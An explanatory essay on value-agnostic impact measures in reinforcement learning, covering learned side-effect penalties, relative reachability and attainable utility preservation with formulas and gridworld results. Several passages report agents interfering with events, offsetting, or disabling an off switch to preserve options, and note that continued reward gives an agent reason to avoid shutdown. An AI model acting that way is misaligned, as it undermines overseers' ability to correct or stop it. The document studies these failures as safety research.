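# Value-agnostic impact measures as a fallback for features that learned side-effect penalties miss

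## Learned side-effect penalties and the features they leave out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. The designer decides what earns reward. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require and its reward did not account for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that most later work uses. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the shortest path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward gives it no reason to go around. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, similarly defines a side effect as a disruption the agent did not need in order to reach its objective. Knocking over the vase fits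 this definition because the robot could have gone around it.

Deployed machines cause side effects too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The robot may still have performed well by the standard of its instructions.

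Subtracting reward for each broken vase works for vases, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments, describes writing out every safety constraint by hand as "both labor-intensive and brittle". One response is to have the agent learn from people what it should leave alone. The other is to penalize disruption in general, without knowing what people care about. The second approach exists largely because of a weakness in the first, so learned penalties come first here.

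### States, rewards and values

Take a warehouse robot that carries crates from a loading bay to a shelf. At each step it is in a state s, which might record its position and whether it holds a crate, and it takes an action a, such as driving forward. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that this action leads to the state s′, and a reward function r(s, a) gives the number the robot receives. Researchers call the whole package a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from there on:

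V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the value of the current state.

The Q-function does the same for an action. Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts well for its goal:

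Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V is the value under the best policy. The podcast AXRP (2021) offers a plainer gloss: Q-values measure how well you can achieve your goals. Each goal has its own Q-function. The same robot in the same spot has one set of Q-values for delivering crates and another for reaching its charger, a fact that matters a good deal later on. Most of the methods below also need a no-op, the action of doing nothing, as a point of comparison.

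Real environments have too many states to list, so designers describe them by features such as the robot's location, the position of each box, and whether a door is open. The features of a state s form a list of numbers, f(s). The agent computes its rewards, values and penalties from a description called the state representation, which always leaves out parts of the world. Each part it leaves out is called an omitted variable.

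### Three ways of learning what not to disturb

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part for the task and a part for the environment. Designers build a robot for a purpose, so they tend to get the task part roughly right. They forget things in the environment part, which has to cover everything else that might go wrong. A learned penalty estimates the environment part from evidence about people's preferences.

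The most direct evidence about which side effects a user permits is the user's answer to a question. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent sorts its features into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until told otherwise. In the paper's example, a robot must turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The fastest path dirties a carpet, while slower ones open a door or push aside boxes that might hold something fragile. The algorithm first discards every unknown feature that no optimal plan would change, whatever the user's answers, which rules out one box and one door. The robot may then ask a single question about at most k of the remaining features. The algorithm picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most reward the robot could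 lose by asking that question instead of the best alternative, given the least favourable case of what the user permits. The method is very safe for the features on its list, since the robot changes none of them without permission. But it assumes that the agent already has a complete model of its environment. If the model has no feature for an object, the robot neither treats that object as locked nor can ask about it.

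*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to infer preferences without asking people questions. People have usually been living in a room before a robot arrives, so if a vase there is still intact, they have probably been walking around it. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, models a person, Alice, who has been acting for some number of steps to maximize a reward θ·f(s), a weighted sum of features of the state, and who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in the state the robot finds, and adjusts the weights θ to make that state as likely as possible. The robot then maximizes a combination of Alice's inferred reward and the reward its designer specified. In a small room laid out as a grid, the algorithm inferred a negative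 weight on broken vases, and the robot went around the vase even though the designer's reward left vases out.

The same researchers found a layout in which this fails. They put the vase far from any sensible route for Alice but directly in the robot's path. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so finding it unbroken was no evidence about her preferences. The algorithm therefore inferred a weight close to zero for broken vases, even though their number was on its feature list, and the robot broke the vase. The algorithm did better when it didn't know Alice's starting point, because it then considered histories in which she might have hit the vase, and the robot avoided it. Shah and colleagues also give a case that uncertainty about the starting point would not fix. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human action, so the algorithm would not infer the preference.

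That work relied on features written by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robot bodies by adding a learned encoder, a network that compresses an observation into a few numbers called latent features. The resulting algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single state. The encoder removes the need to write a feature list, but the features now depend on what information it happens to keep.

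A third approach collects feedback after deployment and keeps it separate from the task. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives the agent two objectives in strict order, first to do the task and then to reduce the side-effect penalty. A quantity called slack sets how much task performance the agent may give up for the second objective. If the user would accept a delivery that takes 15 percent longer, the agent looks for the plan with the smallest penalty within that margin. The agent fits a regression model to human feedback and uses it to predict the penalty in situations nobody has commented on. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compares several kinds of feedback on a 15-by-15 grid where a robot pushes a box and should keep it off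 certain floor surfaces. Corrections, where a person stops the robot and names an acceptable action, worked with few samples. Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions substantially reduced the penalty after 500 samples, provided the person rejected mild harms as well as severe ones. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because they give no information about places the demonstrator never went.

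### Why feedback cannot reach an absent feature

All three methods end in a function of features. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

P(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Here f₁ might count scratched shelves and f₂ spilled crates, and each weight records how much people mind. Now take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in some variable z that none of the features depends on. The two feature lists are identical, f(s) = f(s′), and therefore

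P(s′) − P(s) = w·(f(s′) − f(s)) = w·0 = 0.

The penalty is constant in z whatever the weights are, so more answers from the supervisor would not change this result. The result also holds for penalties that are not sums. If two states differ only in z, f(s) is the same for both, so any function g(f(s)) is too.

A listed feature with a weight of zero, like the faraway vase, also adds nothing to the penalty. The right evidence would have changed the vase's weight, but a feature missing from the list has no weight to change.

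Saisubramanian and colleagues showed this effect in a box-pushing experiment. Their penalty model normally received two features, whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on. When they removed the surface from the robot's state, a reasonable choice because the delivery task does not need it, the robots became worse at avoiding side effects. The researchers note that feedback can become contradictory under these conditions. For example, suppose half of the pushes in the training data cross a rug, at a penalty of 10, and the other half cross bare floor, at a penalty of 0. A model that receives only the pushing feature must predict the same penalty for both, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is 5. The robot is then penalized equally for pushing the box on either surface, so it has no incentive to go around the rug.

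A learned penalty can sometimes prevent damage to a feature the agent doesn't represent, if that damage regularly occurs together with a feature it does represent. For example, a robot that records its own location can learn to avoid the square where the rug lies without representing rugs. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) explicitly rely on this in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*. They assume that side effects correlate with features in the agent's state, and say that the method's success depends on how faithful that state is.

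Later work has improved how agents learn penalties and divide them among themselves more than it has reduced their dependence on designated features. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose both the state to ask about and the form of the question, taking into account the effort each kind of feedback requires. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses harms that robots cause only together, such as when several of them carry large shelves into a narrow corridor and block it for human workers. The penalty is still a function of designated features, including the sizes and locations of the shelves. If the designers had not recorded shelf size, the blame scores could not have reflected it.

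### A cracked pipe, three ways

Suppose the warehouse robot has had months of feedback. Its learned penalty covers scratched shelving, spilled goods and blocked aisles, and it has become good at avoiding all three. It then finds a shortcut over a low step, but it is carrying a heavy crate and lands hard enough to crack a water pipe. The task reward stays the same, or rises slightly because the delivery was faster, and the learned penalty doesn't change. There are three possible explanations for the unchanged penalty, and each calls for a different repair.

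In the simplest case, the pipe runs along the floor in plain view, and the robot's state has an entry for it that changes from "intact" to "cracked". The penalty has no term for pipes because no supervisor mentioned them. One more question to a supervisor would fix this, if someone thought to ask it before the accident. The faraway vase also belongs here, because the robot's state recorded it and only its weight in the penalty was wrong.

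In another version, the pipe is in the camera's view, but the robot plans from a handful of numbers that an encoder computes from the image. A hairline crack changes a few pixels out of thousands, and the encoder outputs the same numbers before and after. No setting of the weights can separate two identical lists of numbers, so somebody has to change the encoder rather than ask the supervisor more questions.

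The pipe might instead run behind a wall. If the jolt cracks it there, no sensor reading changes and the robot drives on. A better encoder would not help, because the image never contained the information. The robot would need data from a pressure gauge, or a person to notice the damp and tell it what happened.

In both the encoder and wall stories, the condition of the pipe is an omitted variable because the state from which the robot computes everything does not record it. The robot with the visible pipe did have this information and only lacked a reason to act on it. A method that supplies the reason might help that robot without helping the others.

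The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues comes close to this distinction. It classifies side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, whether they are certain or occur by chance, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they interfere with the task. They treat an effect as fully observed, partially observed or unobserved, depending on the agent's sensors and state representation. They also caution that observing an effect is different from recognizing it as a harm. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anyone minds scratches.

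The scratched wall is the same kind of case as the visible pipe. The taxonomy's "unobserved" label is coarser, because it can cover both a detail that the encoder dropped and one that no sensor picked up, and that difference matters when choosing a repair.

They also point out an advantage of learned penalties. When a person supplies the feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the harm, not the harm itself. A robot that is told "you broke something" every time it takes the step can learn to avoid the step, even if a wall hides the damage. They write that an agent that has to identify harms by itself needs much more general knowledge of the world.

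### Penalizing lost options instead

If the list of things people care about will always be incomplete, perhaps the agent can fall back on a measure that doesn't need the list. A value-agnostic measure computes impact without information about what people care about. Arbital's *Low impact* is an early source for the idea. Which variables an agent must not disturb is a complicated question about human values, and missing one could be catastrophic, so *Low impact* proposes building an agent that tries to disturb fewer variables, whatever they are. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" is simpler to learn than everything people want.

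Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect value-agnostic penalties to track harm. They argue that side effects are negative on average, because they push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. Lindner and colleagues likewise treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the environment part of the reward. The measures discussed here narrow "large changes" to lost or altered options. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue randomly generated goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, scales this second method up from toy problems. If the robot cracks a pipe it cannot mend, it can no longer reach any state with an intact pipe, and any goal that requires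 running water becomes harder. The measures can therefore penalize the crack even if nobody has mentioned pipes.

Shah and colleagues ran a version of relative reachability alongside their own algorithm, which provides a small test of the fallback. In the room with the faraway vase, where the inferred preferences failed, the robot with the reachability penalty went around the vase, because the penalty does not depend on evidence about Alice. The inferred preferences did better in another environment, where a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running, the supply of batteries was limited, and the robot's instructions did not mention the train. The reachability penalty counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop, while the robot with inferred preferences delivered the battery. Because the penalty ignores human values, it protects things nobody listed but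 also obstructs changes that people would have welcomed.

In both rooms, however, the state recorded the vase, the train and the batteries. The fallback had the full description and lacked only the preferences, so those tests match the case of the visible pipe. The literature is less settled on the other two pipes. In their table of methods, Saisubramanian and colleagues list relative reachability as an approach for observable side effects and attainable utility preservation as applicable whether or not the agent can observe them. But in the text they write that methods built on auxiliary goals assume a state representation good enough to calculate the deviations, and so do not directly apply where the representation does not match the environment.

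## Relative reachability: penalizing lost access to states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned lost access to states, such as those with an intact pipe, into a number that an agent can subtract from its reward. At each time step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action led to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d measures the difference between the two states, and the weight β scales the penalty for that difference.

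Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a hard rule because some tasks need irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Under a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the second or two a robot saves by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. The designer can choose the deviation measure and the baseline separately, and can choose either one badly.

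### From reachability to relative reachability

Suppose the agent earns 1 for arriving at state y and nothing anywhere else, with a discount factor γᵣ. The reachability of y from x is the value of x under the best policy for this small task:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.9³ = 0.729, the current state has reachability 1, and a state the agent can never get to has reachability 0. To compute R, start from R(y; y) = 1 and apply, for every other x,

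R(x; y) = γᵣ · max over actions a of Σ T(z | x, a) R(z; y)

where the sum runs over the possible next states z. Each pass carries the values one step further out from y. Setting γᵣ = 1 removes the cost of time, and R becomes the highest probability of ever getting to y. In a deterministic environment, where each action has a single fixed outcome, this undiscounted version is always 1 or 0.

An obvious deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability:

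d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If the task itself requires an irreversible step, the agent receives the full penalty from that step on, and the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further side effects.

Relative reachability (RR) compares access to every state, where unreachability looks at only one:

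d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the state space S, and |S| is the number of states. For each x, the formula takes the reachability of x from the baseline, subtracts its reachability from the current state, and keeps the result only if it is positive, meaning that reachability was lost.

A small room shows the difference. The robot can stand on the left or the right, and there are two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In one step the robot can change position or break either vase, but it cannot mend anything. The baseline is the robot on the left with both vases intact, and from there it can reach all 8 states. Without discounting, the penalties are:

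| Vases the robot has broken | States it can still reach | Relative reachability | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 |

Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty, as it should, but it adds only 0.25 because the first breakage had already removed half of the states in which the second vase was intact. In a room with many vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so ten broken vases give a penalty of 0.999 and the eleventh adds about 0.0005. Relative reachability does penalize greater damage more, but for independent objects like these, each breakage adds only half as much as the one before.

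With discounting, the measure also gives a small penalty for changes the agent can undo. With γᵣ = 0.9, the penalty for breaking one vase in this room is about 0.45. The penalty for stepping from left to right is about 0.045, because the states with the robot on the left are now one step further away. If a robot could repair a vase slowly, the discounted measure would penalize it for the delay.

Comparing states one by one also detects when the robot replaces one loss with another. Suppose that vase 2 would have broken if the robot had done nothing, and that the robot saves it but breaks vase 1. The robot can reach 4 states either way, but it has lost access to the two with vase 1 intact and vase 2 broken, so the penalty is 2/8 = 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues get the same penalty in a version of the example without positions. They contrast relative reachability with empowerment, an older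 measure of how much control an agent has over its future state. A penalty on lost empowerment could be zero here, since the agent has as many options as it would have had by doing nothing.

Replacing the truncation max(·, 0) with an absolute value would penalize gains in reachability as well as losses. Attainable utility preservation generalizes the measure by replacing "reach state x" with arbitrary goals.

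All of these options belong to the agent. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical because they record what the agent can attain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar observation about attainable utility preservation and the future-task method described below. Relative reachability therefore protects people only to the extent that their options overlap with the agent's. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the only key, the warehouse staff lose access to the room, but the robot's own reachability barely changes.

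### Choosing the state to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when the agent is the only source of change, but most environments also change on their own, and the agent is then penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show this problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Compared with the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a loss of options, so the agent has an incentive to knock the sushi off before the person can eat it, which the researchers call interference.

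The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline has its own problem, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase instead of sushi, the vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so rescuing it puts the agent in a state that differs from the baseline. A discounted measure then penalizes the agent slightly at every step, because it would need some time to reach the broken-vase states. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties.

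The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant over time. Krakovna told AXRP that an agent that acts continuously ends up comparing its surroundings with a world in which it never acted, and that world increasingly differs from the present one. Naiff and Goel add that reversing old changes can do serious harm, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

To remove offsetting, the stepwise inaction baseline uses the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with a no-op. The agent is then penalized once for each change, in the same step that it receives any reward for it. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

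Comparing only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the breakage would have happened under a no-op anyway, so the agent never pays. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The agent runs one rollout from its current state and another from the baseline, and replaces each reachability value with a weighted average along the rollout:

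RV(s; x) = (1 − γ) · [R(s₀; x) + γR(s₁; x) + γ²R(s₂; x) + …]

where s₀ = s and s₁, s₂, … are the states that follow under inaction. A loss that begins k steps later keeps a share γᵏ of its full weight. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt counts for 98 percent of an immediate breakage.

Rollouts depend on assumptions about what happens when the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers jumping and has to evaluate the jump as if it could take no action to land. The no-op may also be disastrous. A car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash. A policy such as "follow the road" would be a better default, but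 somebody has to write one for each task.

Two years later, the same group (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) described a more basic problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to go to a shop and must open the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout correctly predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent is penalized for the vase at that moment. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. An inaction baseline that runs from the start, when the door was shut, does give the agent a reason to close it.

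So people often want the agent to offset a means to the end, like opening the door, but not the end itself, like rescuing the vase. Krakovna preferred the stepwise baseline until this case changed her mind. The 2020 paper recommends running inaction from the start and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact and not just for the moment of rescue.

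Lindner and colleagues object to this division of labour for three reasons. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of finishing the task. Many tasks have no distinct finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal model of the environment to protect the consequences of reaching the goal while letting the agent undo everything else, but they have no version of this for tasks without a goal state. These objections seem to me to describe the difficulty correctly, and no baseline so far resolves all of them.

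### Results in Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure on three gridworlds. Sushi tests for interference, and Vase, in which the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, tests for offsetting. In Box, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still move it.

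The agent was a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate Q-value for each action in each state and adjusts it from experience. It trained for 10,000 episodes, acting less and less randomly over the first 9,000, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. With no penalty the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. The truncated versions of the measures did as follows:

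| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| RR | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| RR, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
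| RR, undiscounted | Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| RR | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The unreachability penalty failed in Box with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and cannot restore the original arrangement, so both routes get a penalty of 1 and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the shorter route more because it puts the box in a corner, where the agent loses access to every state in which the box is anywhere else.

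Unreachability with the starting state baseline passed Sushi by accident. It should have led to interference, but the belt keeps moving, so the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty was therefore constant and had no effect on the agent's behaviour. Undiscounted RR passed Vase with the inaction baseline for a sounder reason. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. With absolute differences instead of truncation, the agent was penalized for the options it had gained by saving the vase, and it put the vase back.

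Truncation did worse in a further test with an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. Staying switched on gives an agent more options than it would have under the baseline, and a truncated measure ignores gains. However, penalizing gains also discourages changes that people would like.

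The scores show how well each combination can perform with a well-chosen weight. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function hidden from the agent. That function encodes the designer's true preferences, including the side effect, so a designer who already had it would hardly need the penalty. Krakovna suggested to AXRP that, outside a test, one could start with a β high enough that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent starts to work. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, and that lowering β by a fixed step could take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility preservation, replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as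 it runs, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Side effects as lost future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to match people's intuitions about impact. The 2020 paper derives nearly the same formula from a reason to care about side effects, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Breaking a vase matters, for example, because a later task might be to put flowers in it.

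The agent therefore receives an extra reward for its ability to carry out an unknown future task. Each task is to reach a particular goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent needs n steps to reach the goal, the task is worth γⁿ. The extra reward is β times the average value over all goals, with a weight of 1 at the end of an episode and 1 − γ at every earlier step.

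In this simple form, the reward leads the agent to interfere. Suppose a world has two states, and x₀ changes irreversibly to x₁ unless the agent prevents it. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by preventing the change whenever x₀ is more than 1 − γ times as likely as x₁ to be the future goal. With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves events alone only if x₁ is at least 100 times as likely as x₀ to be the goal. If all goals are equally likely, it always interferes.

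To remove this incentive, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task and then pursues the same future goal. The real agent is rewarded only once both agents have reached that goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the value of the task becomes γ^max(n, m). If the person eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent earns nothing by saving it. Since max(n, m) is never smaller than m, no policy can earn more of this reward than doing nothing, so an agent without a current task has no reason to interfere.

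The link to relative reachability takes one line. In a deterministic world,

γ^max(n, m) = min(γⁿ, γᵐ) = γᵐ − max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0)

The last term is the loss in reachability for a single goal, and d_RR is the average of this loss over all goals. The agent cannot influence the γᵐ term, which depends only on what would have happened under inaction. Maximizing the future-task reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing the RR penalty. In the room with two vases and no discounting, an agent that has broken one vase can complete half of the eight possible tasks, and this fraction equals 1 minus its penalty of 0.5.

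The proof against interference does not hold in worlds with chance events. If a person walks in and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the agent should not stop the person in those cases or break the vase itself in the others. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the comparison has to be with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but nobody can do that in a real room. Lindner and colleagues would compare the probabilities of outcomes instead, because in a chaotic environment a single alternative history differs from the actual one in many irrelevant ways. But an agent that always stopped the person, and then broke the vase itself 10 percent of the time, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged, so this comparison would not penalize it.

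For the experiments, the group kept Sushi and Box and used a different Vase world, in which a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. They added two Soko-coin puzzles, where the agent collects two or three coins among an equal number of boxes and can save time by pushing boxes into places they can't be moved from. They compared an exact computation with a learned one. The learned version uses one small network to encode the current state as five numbers and another to encode the goal as five numbers, then combines them to estimate the goal's value. It trains on 10 goals at a time, drawn from 100 stored states that the agent has encountered.

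The table gives the average number per episode of interference behaviours for Sushi and of side effects for the other environments. The exact agents ran with 10 random seeds and the learned ones with 50.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
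| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return fails in Soko-coin for the same reason that unreachability fails in Box. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so doing the task makes returning impossible, and the agent then has no return reward left to lose by causing side effects. The exact future-task reward with a baseline avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run.

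The learned version prevented 88 percent of the side effects in Vase, 78 percent in Box, about 74 percent in the smaller Soko-coin puzzle and 65 percent in the larger one. It prevented a smaller share as the worlds grew, and even the largest was only a puzzle with three boxes. The method of choosing β, however, was more realistic than in 2018 because it required no hidden score for side effects. The researchers took the highest value at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or 90 percent of it for the learned version.

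### States the agent has never met

The formula for relative reachability averages over every state in S, but the programs in these experiments had no list of those states. In the 2018 implementation, the reachability between any two different states starts at 0. When the agent moves from one state to another, the program updates the entries for every pair of states linked by a path that includes this move. A state the agent has never entered keeps a reachability of 0 from every other state, so its term in the sum is max(0 − 0, 0) = 0, and losing access to it adds no penalty.

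Suppose the warehouse robot wedges a crate in the doorway of a storeroom it has never entered and can't get the crate out again. The robot is penalized for the crate positions it has seen before and can no longer restore, but not for losing access to the storeroom. Its state could describe the robot standing inside, and its sensors would work there, so neither the encoder nor the sensors cause the omission. The storeroom is missing only from the penalty, just as pipes are missing from a learned penalty when no supervisor mentions them. Exploring the storeroom would close this gap, but asking a supervisor more questions would not.

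The table of reachabilities errs in the other direction for a state the agent has just entered. Until the agent finds a way out, every other state appears unreachable from there, so the penalty is too high. In a small gridworld, thousands of episodes of partly random movement correct most errors of both kinds. During those episodes the agent also does the damage it is supposed to learn to avoid, because a Q-learner has to receive a penalty before it can learn which action causes it. This is harmless in simulation, but a robot can't train this way around real pipes.

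The learned future-task reward is narrower still, because it draws goals only from the 100 stored states. A state that the agent visits once has a 1 percent chance of replacing one of these and becoming a possible goal. The networks take a description of the goal as input, so they could in principle estimate the value of a goal the agent has never met, but the program never uses them this way. The stored states will usually represent common conditions, such as a pipe that is intact in almost every state the robot visits, but may not represent rare ones.

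### Why the exact measure does not scale

Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact form of RR is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. It requires computing reachability between all pairs of states, and each added object multiplies the number of states. A robot with 100 possible positions and 20 objects that are each intact or broken has 100 × 2²⁰ states, or about 105 million, which makes roughly 10¹⁶ pairs. The 2018 implementation also relied on a perfect model of the environment to work out what a no-op would have led to. The 2020 agents estimated this from their own experience of no-ops, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried one.

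Exact states are also the wrong target in a large world, because the agent will almost never return to precisely the same one. Krakovna and colleagues define a version that gives partial credit for getting close. At each step the agent earns e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between its current state and the target, so an exact match earns 1 and a distant state earns almost nothing. If δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, this reduces to the original definition. The designer now has to supply the distance function, and so decide which differences between states are small.

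Another shortcut is to judge only whether an action is reversible, which needs no table of pairs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that use software tools, mentions earlier work in which agents learn this from the order in which observations usually occur. But this method would label both routes in Box "irreversible" without distinguishing between them, which is the problem relative reachability was meant to solve.

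In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues themselves suggested averaging over a set of representative states, for instance by having the agent learn separate policies for reaching distinct parts of its environment. This keeps the graded penalty and makes the sum feasible to compute. The choice of representatives then determines what the penalty covers, since the agent isn't penalized for losing access to a state that none of them resembles.

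## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changed ability to pursue random goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the long list of states with a short list of goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task. The agent never pursues these goals, but it estimates how well it could pursue each one and loses reward for any action that changes an estimate. In the paper's experiments, the auxiliary goals were randomly generated and contained no information about what people care about.

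### The penalty and its scale

Each auxiliary goal has its own Q-function, Qᵢ. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The comparison is with doing nothing for one step, so this is the stepwise inaction baseline, and the no-op itself never costs anything.

The size of a Q-value is arbitrary. Doubling all the rewards for a goal doubles its Q-values without changing the best way to pursue it. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now:

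Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent's reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

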